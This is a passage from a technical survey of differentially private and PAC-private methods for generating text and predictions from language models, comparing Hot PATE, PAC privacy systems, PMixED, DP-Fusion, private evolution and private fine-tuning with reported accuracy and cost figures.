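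Cohen and colleagues state that Hot PATE needs only API access to a commercial model. But the API must either accept the shared random numbers or return the probabilities of all the tokens, and the OpenAI API they tried returned only the top five. An operator could estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times, but this takes more queries when more tokens are suitable.

For generating large synthetic datasets, Ponomareva and colleagues instead recommend a simplified version of Amin and colleagues' 2024 method, because it is fairly simple, has a standard guarantee and can produce thousands of examples. Ponomareva also co-wrote the 2025 paper that tested this version. Still, the simplified version has results for complete datasets at a stated ε, whereas Hot PATE's evidence comes from single votes and simulations.

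## Would a different privacy guarantee make generation affordable?

Apart from SubMix, which relaxes the definition of DP slightly, the systems described so far keep the full guarantee and try to use less of the privacy budget. Two recent systems instead weaken the guarantee. One assumes that the observer starts out unsure which records the model learned from, whereas DP allows for an observer who knows all but one of them. The other protects only words marked as sensitive.

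### PAC privacy

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) defines privacy by a guessing game. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. A data holder draws a dataset at random from a known distribution, runs a program on it and publishes the output. An observer with unlimited computing power, who knows the distribution and the program, then tries to guess something about the dataset. The program is private if no such observer can succeed with more than a stated probability.

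Suppose a hospital has 2,000 records and trains a model on a random half of them. Before seeing any output, an observer has a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether Alice's record is in that half. PAC privacy limits how much the output can raise that chance.

The limit depends on the mutual information between the secret S and the output Y, which measures how much the output changes the observer's beliefs on average:

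$$I(S;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\Pr[S\mid Y]}{\Pr[S]}\right].$$

If the best guess succeeds with probability p₀ before the release and p after it, then

$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\le I(S;Y).$$

The same inequality covers guesses about one person, a group or the whole selection, as long as p₀ is known.

The data holder sets the noise by running the program on many possible datasets and measuring how much the outputs vary, so nobody has to work out the program's sensitivity. Stable outputs need little noise, and outputs that are identical across the datasets need none.

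For example, suppose a share π of the possible datasets lead to one token and the rest lead to another. Write each token as a vector with a single 1. To keep the mutual information below b, the noise along the line between the two vectors needs a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{b}}.$$

σ is 0.5/√b if the datasets split evenly, but only 0.088/√b, less than a fifth as much, if one dataset in 128 leads to a different token. A worst-case DP calculation would require the same noise in both cases, because it has to hide a changed vote however rarely one occurs. PAC privacy limits the average leakage over the possible datasets, so an unusual dataset can get much less protection.

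The guarantee also depends on what the observer knows at the start. Xiao and Devadas show that DP implies PAC privacy under suitable assumptions about the data, but the reverse is not true in general.

### A million private answers

*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) applies the idea to a classifier that answers a long series of questions. An observer can learn from earlier answers, so noise that would be sufficient against someone who knows nothing may be too weak later in the series. Previous methods either had a privacy bound that grew with the square of the number of answers or needed as much noise as DP.

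In their solution, the operator calculates what the best possible observer would believe. The operator keeps a probability for each possible dataset, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every answer, and uses them to set the noise for the next one. Each answer then adds at most b to the mutual information, so T answers add at most bT, even if the observer chooses questions based on earlier answers.

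To make this practical, Zhu and colleagues consider only 128 possible datasets. They put each record in 64 randomly chosen ones, train a model on each dataset, and secretly choose one model to answer the questions.

With b = 2⁻³² per answer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs was 87.8%, compared with 95.8% for the same models without noise and 97.4% for a model trained on all the data. The noise reduced accuracy more on film reviews, from 85.1% to 69.1%. The accuracy of a PATE-style vote with the same limit on membership guessing fell as the number of questions grew, eventually to the level of random guessing. However, that comparison used worst-case accounting, which doesn't lower PATE's calculated privacy loss when its teachers agree.

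They also used 210,000 private answers to label public images and trained a student on the labels that seemed reliable. The student reached 91.9% accuracy, and the bound on membership guessing was 50.5%.

### From labels to text

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani extended the method to text in September 2026. Their private corpus has 2,048 Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103 and 16 planted test records. They assign each record to 64 of 128 overlapping datasets, which they call worlds. For each world, they train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an unchanged copy of GPT-2. They choose one world at random as the secret.

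The system generates each token as follows:

1. Public GPT-2 lists its 200 most likely next tokens.
2. Each of the 128 adapted models votes for one token on the list.
3. The operator measures how much the votes disagree, giving more weight to worlds that are more likely to be the secret one given the earlier noisy votes. This disagreement determines the noise.
4. The operator adds the noise to the secret world's vote and releases the token with the highest score, considering only tokens that got at least one vote.
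5. The operator updates the probabilities of the worlds and adds the token to every model's text.

When the models sample their votes, they share random numbers, as in Hot PATE, and this again adds no privacy loss.

The privacy bound for a million tokens takes only a few lines to derive. With b = 2⁻³² per token,

$$bT=\frac{10^6}{2^{32}}\approx0.000233.$$

The starting success rate p₀ is ½. For p close to ½, the left side of the inequality above is about 2(p − ½)², so

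$$p\le\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{0.000233}{2}}\approx0.5108.$$

An observer who sees a million tokens, or 5,000 replies of 200 tokens each, can therefore guess with at most 51.08% accuracy whether a given record was in the secret world. Four times as many tokens would double the margin above 50%.

### Why the noise does so little harm

The table shows how often each system predicted the next token of real text correctly.

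| System | Picks the likeliest token | Samples a token |
|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 38.2% | 25.6% |
| One model trained on all the articles | 43.9% | 31.5% |
| PAC system without noise | 42.8% | 30.7% |
| PAC system, b = 2⁻³² | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Share of the fine-tuning gain kept | 74% | 84% |

Most of the loss comes from training each model on only half the articles. The noise made no measurable difference, and accuracy was nearly the same at b = 2⁻⁴ as at b = 2⁻³².

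The noise is still enormous. When the worlds split evenly between two tokens at b = 2⁻³², σ is 32,768 and the two votes are only √2 apart, so the secret world's choice wins about 50.0009% of the time. In effect, the system picks at random among the tokens that got any votes, so a token with one vote out of 128 is released about as often as one with 127.

Random picks do little harm because the models rarely disagree. At 83% of positions, all 128 models voted for the same token, and a unanimous vote needs no noise. When they disagreed, their votes were usually split between two tokens. In 70% of those cases no model had voted for the correct token, and in the rest the majority was right only about half the time. In classification the majority is usually right, so ignoring it lowers accuracy more.

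The bound also overstates the leakage. Since there are only 128 possible secrets, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani could estimate the mutual information directly from the operator's probabilities. It was about 17% of bT, probably because a unanimous token reveals nothing but still adds b to the bound.

Running the 128 models together took 30 milliseconds per token, about five times as long as running one model.

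### The comparison with PMixED

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared their system with PMixED, which mixes each private model's predictions with public ones. DP and PAC privacy are measured in different units, so they capped the success rate of membership guessing at 73.1% for both systems. This corresponds to ε ≈ 1 under DP and a total mutual information of 0.111 under PAC privacy.

The table shows how much of the private models' improvement over public GPT-2 remained after privacy protection was applied. PMixED has two columns because one version of its accounting omits the privacy loss added by converting Rényi DP to ordinary DP, which gives it a larger privacy budget than it should have.

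| Tokens released | PAC system | PMixED, larger budget | PMixED, correct budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.4% | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| 10,000 | 98.1% | 19.3% | 8.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% |

With PMixED's best settings for a million tokens, the public model alone produced 85% of the tokens under the larger privacy budget and 98% under the correct budget.

The 98% is relative to the same models without noise, so it does not include the loss from training on half the articles. PMixED also had at most 32 teachers, compared with 80 in its original tests, because the corpus was small. Its best settings nearly always used all 32, so a larger corpus might have improved its results.

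A more serious problem is that an equal limit on guessing does not mean equal protection. PMixED's guarantee is meant to hold against an observer who knows every other record in the training data, while the PAC guarantee assumes that the observer has no outside information about which world was chosen. Someone who knew which records were in each world, and whether ten people other than Alice were in the secret world, could usually identify that world, and therefore Alice's status, without reading any output. The comparison shows how much accuracy can be kept by assuming a less informed observer, but not that PAC privacy is a better way to provide the same protection.

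### A memorised secret still comes out

The 16 planted records tested whether the system would reveal memorised text. None of the models learned the records well enough to vote for them, so for two of the records, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made every model whose world contained the record vote for the token that completed it.

Without noise, the output revealed almost perfectly whether the record was in the secret world. At b = 2⁻¹⁶, the output did not measurably reveal this, but the system still released the memorised token about half the time in either case.

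This follows from the voting rule. Half of the models vote for the memorised token and half vote for something else, so the noise makes either outcome about equally likely. With PATE, only one teacher would have been trained on the record, so the token would get one vote and the noise would almost always hide it.

A longer secret would appear in full less often. If it had ten tokens, and the other models agreed on an alternative to each one, about one attempt in a thousand would reproduce it. A million tokens allow 100,000 attempts, which would reproduce the secret about 100 times.

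The guarantee allows this because it hides only which half of the corpus the operator chose, and it assumes the observer already knows the whole corpus. By this measure, the operator could publish every record in full with zero leakage, since the complete corpus is the same whichever half was chosen. In a hospital's corpus, both the text of Alice's record and the fact that it is there are sensitive, and the guarantee protects neither.

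The list of 200 public candidates gives some protection, because the system can never release a token that is very unlikely under public GPT-2. The list blocked the planted records made of unusual text. But it would probably not protect a phone number, since any digit is a plausible next token after "her number is".

This gap matters more for text than for classification, where the output is only a label. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani acknowledge that operators who need to keep content secret must add separate protection. Xiao and Devadas's general definition could cover content if the records were random and reconstructing one counted as a successful guess. But the data holder would then need to draw alternative datasets from a realistic distribution of records, such as clinic letters.

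### Protecting only the marked words

DP-Fusion, from Thareja and colleagues, keeps DP's worst-case guarantee but applies it to less of the text. It rewrites a single document after a person or program has marked the sensitive words and sorted them into groups, such as names, dates and places.

For each new token, a language model makes one prediction from the document with all the marked words blanked out, and one more for each group with only that group restored. DP-Fusion then combines the predictions as PMixED does, but uses the prediction from the fully blanked-out document in place of the public model's. The guarantee limits what the output reveals about each group, even to someone who knows the rest of the document.

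The privacy loss still grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In tests on European court cases, ε ranged from 16 to 66 for rewrites of up to 900 tokens. The conversion from Rényi DP accounts for 6.9 of each value.

DP-Fusion's rewrites were hardly better than simple redaction. At the weakest privacy setting, their perplexity on the original document was 1.43, compared with 1.46 for a model given only the redacted document and 1.03 for one given the full document. DP-Fusion therefore closed about 8% of the gap between those two models. The improvement over redaction was larger on medical texts with more sensitive words.

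In one attack, the observer had to pick the true words from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The attack succeeded 63% of the time on rewrites of the full document, 28% on rewrites of the redacted document, and 26–29% on rewrites made with DP-Fusion. The result for redacted documents suggests that the surrounding text gives some clues, which DP-Fusion's guarantee does not cover. The guarantee also does not cover sensitive words that nobody marked, and one standard marking program missed 3.9% of sensitive words.

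### Is it worth relaxing DP?

The best argument for PAC privacy is practical. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model's answers are often far more stable than DP's worst case assumes, and PAC privacy can use this stability without restricting how anyone trains the model. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) makes a similar case for databases, where DP requires an expert to bound the sensitivity of complicated queries in advance.

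PAC privacy also directly limits how often an attack can succeed, which is easier to explain than ε. The limit is lower for attacks on groups, because guessing the status of several people at once is harder to begin with. By contrast, DP's ε grows with the size of the group.

The main objection is that an average can hide rare but severe privacy failures. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes a deliberately bad defence that completely exposes one person and protects everyone else, yet passes the usual tests if the dataset is large enough. *ImpMIA* (2025) argues that an attack that reliably identifies a few people is a serious breach, even if its average success is modest.

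The PAC bound on membership guessing avoids part of this problem because it holds for each record separately. But it still averages over everything the system might output. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) considers a program that publishes its secret outright with probability q and otherwise publishes nothing. Its mutual information is q times the secret's entropy, which is ln 128 ≈ 4.85 for 128 equally likely worlds.

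With the total of 0.111 from the PMixED comparison, q could be as high as 2.3%, so a system that revealed the whole selection about once in 44 runs would satisfy the guarantee. The text system adds noise to every disputed vote and is not built to fail this way, but its stated bound does not rule this out. DP with δ = 0.00001 would allow such a failure at most once in 100,000 runs.

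## When is private prediction a better choice than private training?

Private prediction uses privacy budget for every token it generates. An operator who needs ordinary DP can also avoid this by training one model privately and generating text from it, so private prediction is the better choice only when it has some other advantage, as it does in some situations.

According to *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling*, the most critical question is what an attacker will be able to see. An operator who plans to publish a model or install it on phones needs private training or a PATE student, because teachers and private prompts have no protection of their own. If outsiders see only the answers, the operator can use either private training or private prediction.

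### The price of one answer

Dwork and Feldman worked out how much data a single private answer needs. Take a blood test with an unknown cutoff, where patients at or above it have a disease and patients below it do not. A hospital has labelled records and wants to diagnose new patients with an error of about α. If the test has N possible readings, private training with δ = 0 needs a number of records that grows with log(N)/(εα). On a continuous scale, no number of records is enough. Private prediction needs only

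$$\frac{12\ln(2/\alpha)}{\alpha\varepsilon}$$

records, whatever N is. For α = 0.05 and ε = 1 that is about 885, and the expected error is then at most 14%.

This is because a published cutoff determines the answer for every possible reading, including those right beside it, where the answer can depend on a single record. Most patients' readings are far from the cutoff.

Dwork and Feldman's method sorts the records by reading and starts with a 50% probability of disease. It goes through the records below the new patient's reading from lowest to highest, raising the probability by a factor of roughly e^ε for each sick patient and lowering it by the same factor for each healthy one. Throughout, it keeps the probability between α and 1 − α. It then predicts disease at random, with the final probability.

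For more complicated rules, the amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is. A soft vote among separately trained models needs about d/(εα) records, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no private prediction method can work with far fewer. For linear rules on p features with N values each, d is about p, while private training with δ = 0 needs about p² log(N)/(εα) records. With 20 features of 1,000 values each, private training needs well over a hundred times as many records, ignoring constant factors.

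These results assume that one of the rules labels every input correctly. If none does, good models trained on different records can disagree on many inputs, and the known bound for the ensemble rises to about d/(εα³). The part of the private training bound that depends on ε still grows only in proportion to 1/α, so at α = 0.05 it can be 400 times smaller than the ensemble's bound. Text generation is closer to this case, since there is rarely one correct next word.

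### From one answer to many

If the privacy losses from each answer simply add up, answering B questions takes about B times as much data as answering one. In the example with 20 features, private prediction would lose its advantage after a few hundred questions.

Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability*, showed how to avoid most of this growth in privacy loss when the teachers are stable, that is, when they usually agree by a wide margin. Before each answer, the operator counts how many votes would have to change to produce a different winner. One record can change this count by at most 1. The operator adds noise to the count and, if the result exceeds a threshold, releases the true winner with no further noise. With the sparse vector technique, the privacy loss comes mainly from questions that fail this test. Teachers rarely agree by such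 wide margins on open-ended text.

In *Private Everlasting Prediction*, Naor and colleagues (2023) built a predictor that can answer an unlimited number of questions at one fixed ε. It answers a batch of questions, then trains its next models on those questions and its own answers, so it does not have to keep using the original records. Because the questions become training data, the privacy guarantee has to protect them too.

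This works only if new questions come from the same population as the original records. The main proof also assumes that one of the rules gives every label correctly. Naor and colleagues state that the method extends to other cases, but only if computing time is unlimited. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024) addresses the problem that a few questions from a different population can spoil later answers. Text generation fits these conditions badly, because many next words are acceptable and the contexts drift away from real documents as the model writes.

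### Where the advantage reverses

In *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, van der Maaten and Hannun compared private prediction with private training on MNIST digits, using linear models at ε = 1. With δ = 0, a vote among 256 models did best when there were few questions, but loss perturbation overtook it after about 80 answers. Loss perturbation is a private training method that adds a random term to the quantity that training minimises.

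The ensemble fell behind so quickly because of its voting rule. The rule picks a class with probability proportional to exp(εv/B), where v is the number of votes for that class and B is the planned number of answers. When the teachers vote unanimously, the rule almost always picks their class if 10 answers are planned. It picks that class 73% of the time for 80 answers and only 59% of the time for 100.

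Even this seems too favorable to the ensemble. When a teacher changes its vote, one class loses a vote and another gains one, so by the exponential mechanism's formula the exponent should be half as large. The crossover would then come after about 40 answers.

With δ = 10⁻⁵, loss perturbation and DP-SGD were at least as accurate as the ensemble for every number of questions. But linear models are unusually easy to train privately, and the ensemble's privacy accounting did not use agreement among its members, which is how PATE saves most of its privacy budget. Van der Maaten and Hannun also found that the ensemble was better suited to small training sets.

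### Fine-tuning or prompting?

For text, private training usually means fine-tuning a public model on the private records with DP-SGD. Amin and colleagues compared this approach with their batches of prompts by looking at how well BERT, a small classifier, performed when trained on synthetic text from each. The fine-tuning results came from an earlier paper by Kurakin and colleagues, who used LaMDA, a Google model with 8 billion parameters. Amin and colleagues used Gemma, with 2 billion, so the results reflect the difference in generator as well as the difference in privacy method.

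The table shows the classifier's accuracy on AG News. Accuracy with real articles was 93.7%. The two lower figures for ε = 10 come from the 2025 follow-up with clustered batches, where accuracy with real articles was 93.8%.

| Source of the training text | No privacy limit | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, fine-tuned in three different ways | 88.3–91.8% | 86.9% for one of the three |
| Prompts, 2024 method | 81.2% | 70.4% |
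| Prompts with a base model and clusters, 2025 | – | 85.5% |

Prompting was 7 to 11 points behind even without privacy noise, so the generator or the prompts must account for much of the difference. Better prompting closed most of the gap to the one fine-tuned version in the last column. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the best private fine-tuning remained ahead, although their method matched or beat private tuning of all parameters in some tests.

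The order reversed when they kept only 1,024 of the 120,000 articles. They put the synthetic articles in a prompt and had a small GPT-3 model classify real ones, at ε = 1:

| Synthetic articles in the prompt | Private fine-tuning | Private prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.3% | 73.9% |
| 16 | 68.1% | 80.1% |

Fine-tuning takes a lot of noise when there are few records because it has to protect everything the model could write, while private prediction only has to protect the few articles it releases. With four articles, the results varied by about eight points between runs, so only the gap at 16 articles is convincing. The guarantee is also weak, because δ was about 0.001. The test had no control with articles that the model invented without private data, although such articles had done well on AG News in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

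### Private evolution

A third approach leaves the model unchanged and uses the private records only to choose among texts it has already written. Lin, Gopi and colleagues introduced private evolution for images in 2023, and Xie and colleagues adapted it to text in 2024. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the text version as follows:

1. Prompt a public model for a pool of texts, such as restaurant reviews, without using any private data.
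2. Compute an embedding of every text, public or private.
3. For each private text, give one vote to the most similar text in the pool.
4. Add Gaussian noise to the vote counts and keep the texts with the highest results.
5. Have the model rewrite each of these several times, add the new versions to the pool, and repeat from step 2.

Each private text has one vote per round, like a PATE teacher, but votes on a whole passage instead of a token. Removing a text changes one count by 1 in each round, so T rounds have a Rényi privacy loss of Tλ/(2σ²), however long the passages are. For ten rounds at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise has a standard deviation σ of about 17 votes. If 1,000 private texts vote on a pool of 500 candidate passages, the average candidate gets two votes, so only candidates that resemble many private texts stand out from the noise. A smaller pool gives each candidate more votes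 on average but produces fewer passages.

The operator needs only the text that a model returns, so commercial models work. The private records never go into a prompt. If one person has many records, the operator can scale down those records' votes to limit that person's total influence.

The starting pool is the weak point, because someone has to write prompts that produce roughly the right kind of text, and this is hard if nobody may read the private records. The model must also have been trained on the subject already, since rewriting cannot supply legal or medical language that it never learned.

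The table summarises how Ponomareva and colleagues compare the three approaches for synthetic text.

| | Private fine-tuning | Private prediction with prompts | Private evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to release | Model and text | Text only | Text only |
| Amount of text | Unlimited, with diminishing returns | About 25 passages per 1,000 records at ε = 10 | Up to about the number of private records |
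| Best suited to | More than 10,000 records | Quick prototypes and short texts | Fewer than 5,000 records, or ε below 1 |
| Access needed | Parameters | Token probabilities | Text output |
| Computation | Expensive training, then normal use | Every prompt in the batch, for every token | Several rewrites per text in every round |

### Results on specialised text

*SynBench*, which covers nine datasets from medicine, finance and law, gives a less encouraging picture of all three. Its main comparison left out token-by-token private prediction after the trial mentioned earlier, in which Amin and colleagues' method ran out of privacy budget too soon. That trial used PsyTAR, a set of about 5,000 short posts in which patients describe side effects of antidepressants.

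The researchers had to lower the temperature from 1.5 to 0.5 to get coherent text. The privacy loss per token grows with the inverse square of the temperature, so this change alone made the loss nine times as large. At ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶, with batches of 250 and the published clipping limit, the formula allows about 80 private tokens per batch. The whole dataset would yield roughly 80 posts.

Amin and colleagues generated thousands of examples, but their larger datasets had 120,000 to 560,000 records, and the output grows with the number of batches. Their results are therefore a poor guide for a clinic with 5,000 records.

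Private fine-tuning did badly on PsyTAR too. The table shows F1 scores at ε = 4 for classifiers trained on text from a 1-billion-parameter model. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the classifier finds. EPSVec steers a public model with one noisy vector.

| Dataset | Most common label only | Private fine-tuning | Private evolution | EPSVec | Real data |
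|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsyTAR, patients' posts | 41.8 | 43.1 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 82.1 |
| MIMIC, discharge summaries | 52.5 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 59.4 | 76.3 |
| HoC, cancer research | 9.1 | 16.8 | 8.2 | 28.5 | 74.0 |
| Lc37Fnd, financial news | 50.2 | 58.8 | 48.6 | 52.1 | 82.7 |

No method is always best, and dataset size does not reliably predict which one will be. Larger generators did not consistently help. Using 8 billion parameters improved private fine-tuning's results on PsyTAR but worsened them on a set of asylum cases.

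Some of the better scores may be partly due to text the public model had already seen. *SynBench* estimates that 9.5% of PsyTAR appears in a public web collection, although access to the dataset is restricted. In a controlled test on HoC, the researchers fine-tuned a model whose training data are public, varying the share of private records it had already seen. The classifiers scored 1.3 to 3.4 points higher when the model had seen all of the records than when it had seen none, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is training on real data. Neither private training nor private prediction protects records that were in the public model's original training data.

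### What organisations use

Private training is more mature in practice than private prediction. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an algorithm that developers have used to train production language models on data from users' phones. Each phone trains on its own data, clips the resulting update and sends only that update to a server, which adds noise to the sum of the updates. Google also trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, privately from the start, with a guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to Google, it performs about as well as models trained without privacy protections five years earlier.

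Apple announced a method related to private evolution in April 2025. Apple generates synthetic emails, and the phones of users who have opted in send back noisy reports of which ones are most similar to the users' own messages.

Evidence that anyone runs PATE in a product is much harder to find. The downloads of PATE-GAN software mentioned earlier suggest some use, but they don't show what people do with it. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on DP-SGD. Private models often stayed accurate on well-structured imaging tasks, but became much less accurate under strict privacy when the data were complex or came from underrepresented groups. The review presents PATE as an alternative when the sensitive data are easy to divide.

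### Two worked choices

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 labelled letters and wants to sort 300 public case descriptions into five departments. It can train 250 teachers on 200 letters each and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 to each department's vote count. By the exact formula given earlier, releasing the 300 labels gives ε ≈ 2.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶, however much the teachers agree. If 200 teachers choose one department and 50 choose another, the noisy vote returns the majority's choice more than 99% of the time.

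The hospital could also train one model privately, and with 50,000 letters that might work just as well. Voting is the better choice if the hospital cannot change the model's parameters, or if the letters belong to several hospitals that are not allowed to pool them. Voting also suits a smaller collection. With only 1,000 letters, the hospital could put four in each of 250 prompts without training a model. If it later needs more than a few hundred labels, it can train a student on the labels it already has.

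Suppose a company wants a million synthetic passages of 200 tokens each at ε = 10. By Ponomareva and colleagues' rule of thumb, private prediction would need about 40 million private records. Larger batches would reduce that number. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁸, Amin and colleagues' formula gives batches of about 2,300, even if their published settings work as described. The model would need to make 460 billion predictions, which would cost about $460,000 at the 2025 price of $1 per million tokens, not counting the prompts.

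A privately fine-tuned model would need only 200 million predictions, or about $200 at the same price, plus the cost of training. With a million records, private fine-tuning is clearly the better choice. With 5,000 records, the company could still generate a million passages from a fine-tuned model or with EPSVec at no extra privacy loss, but *SynBench* suggests that most of them might be little like the real ones.
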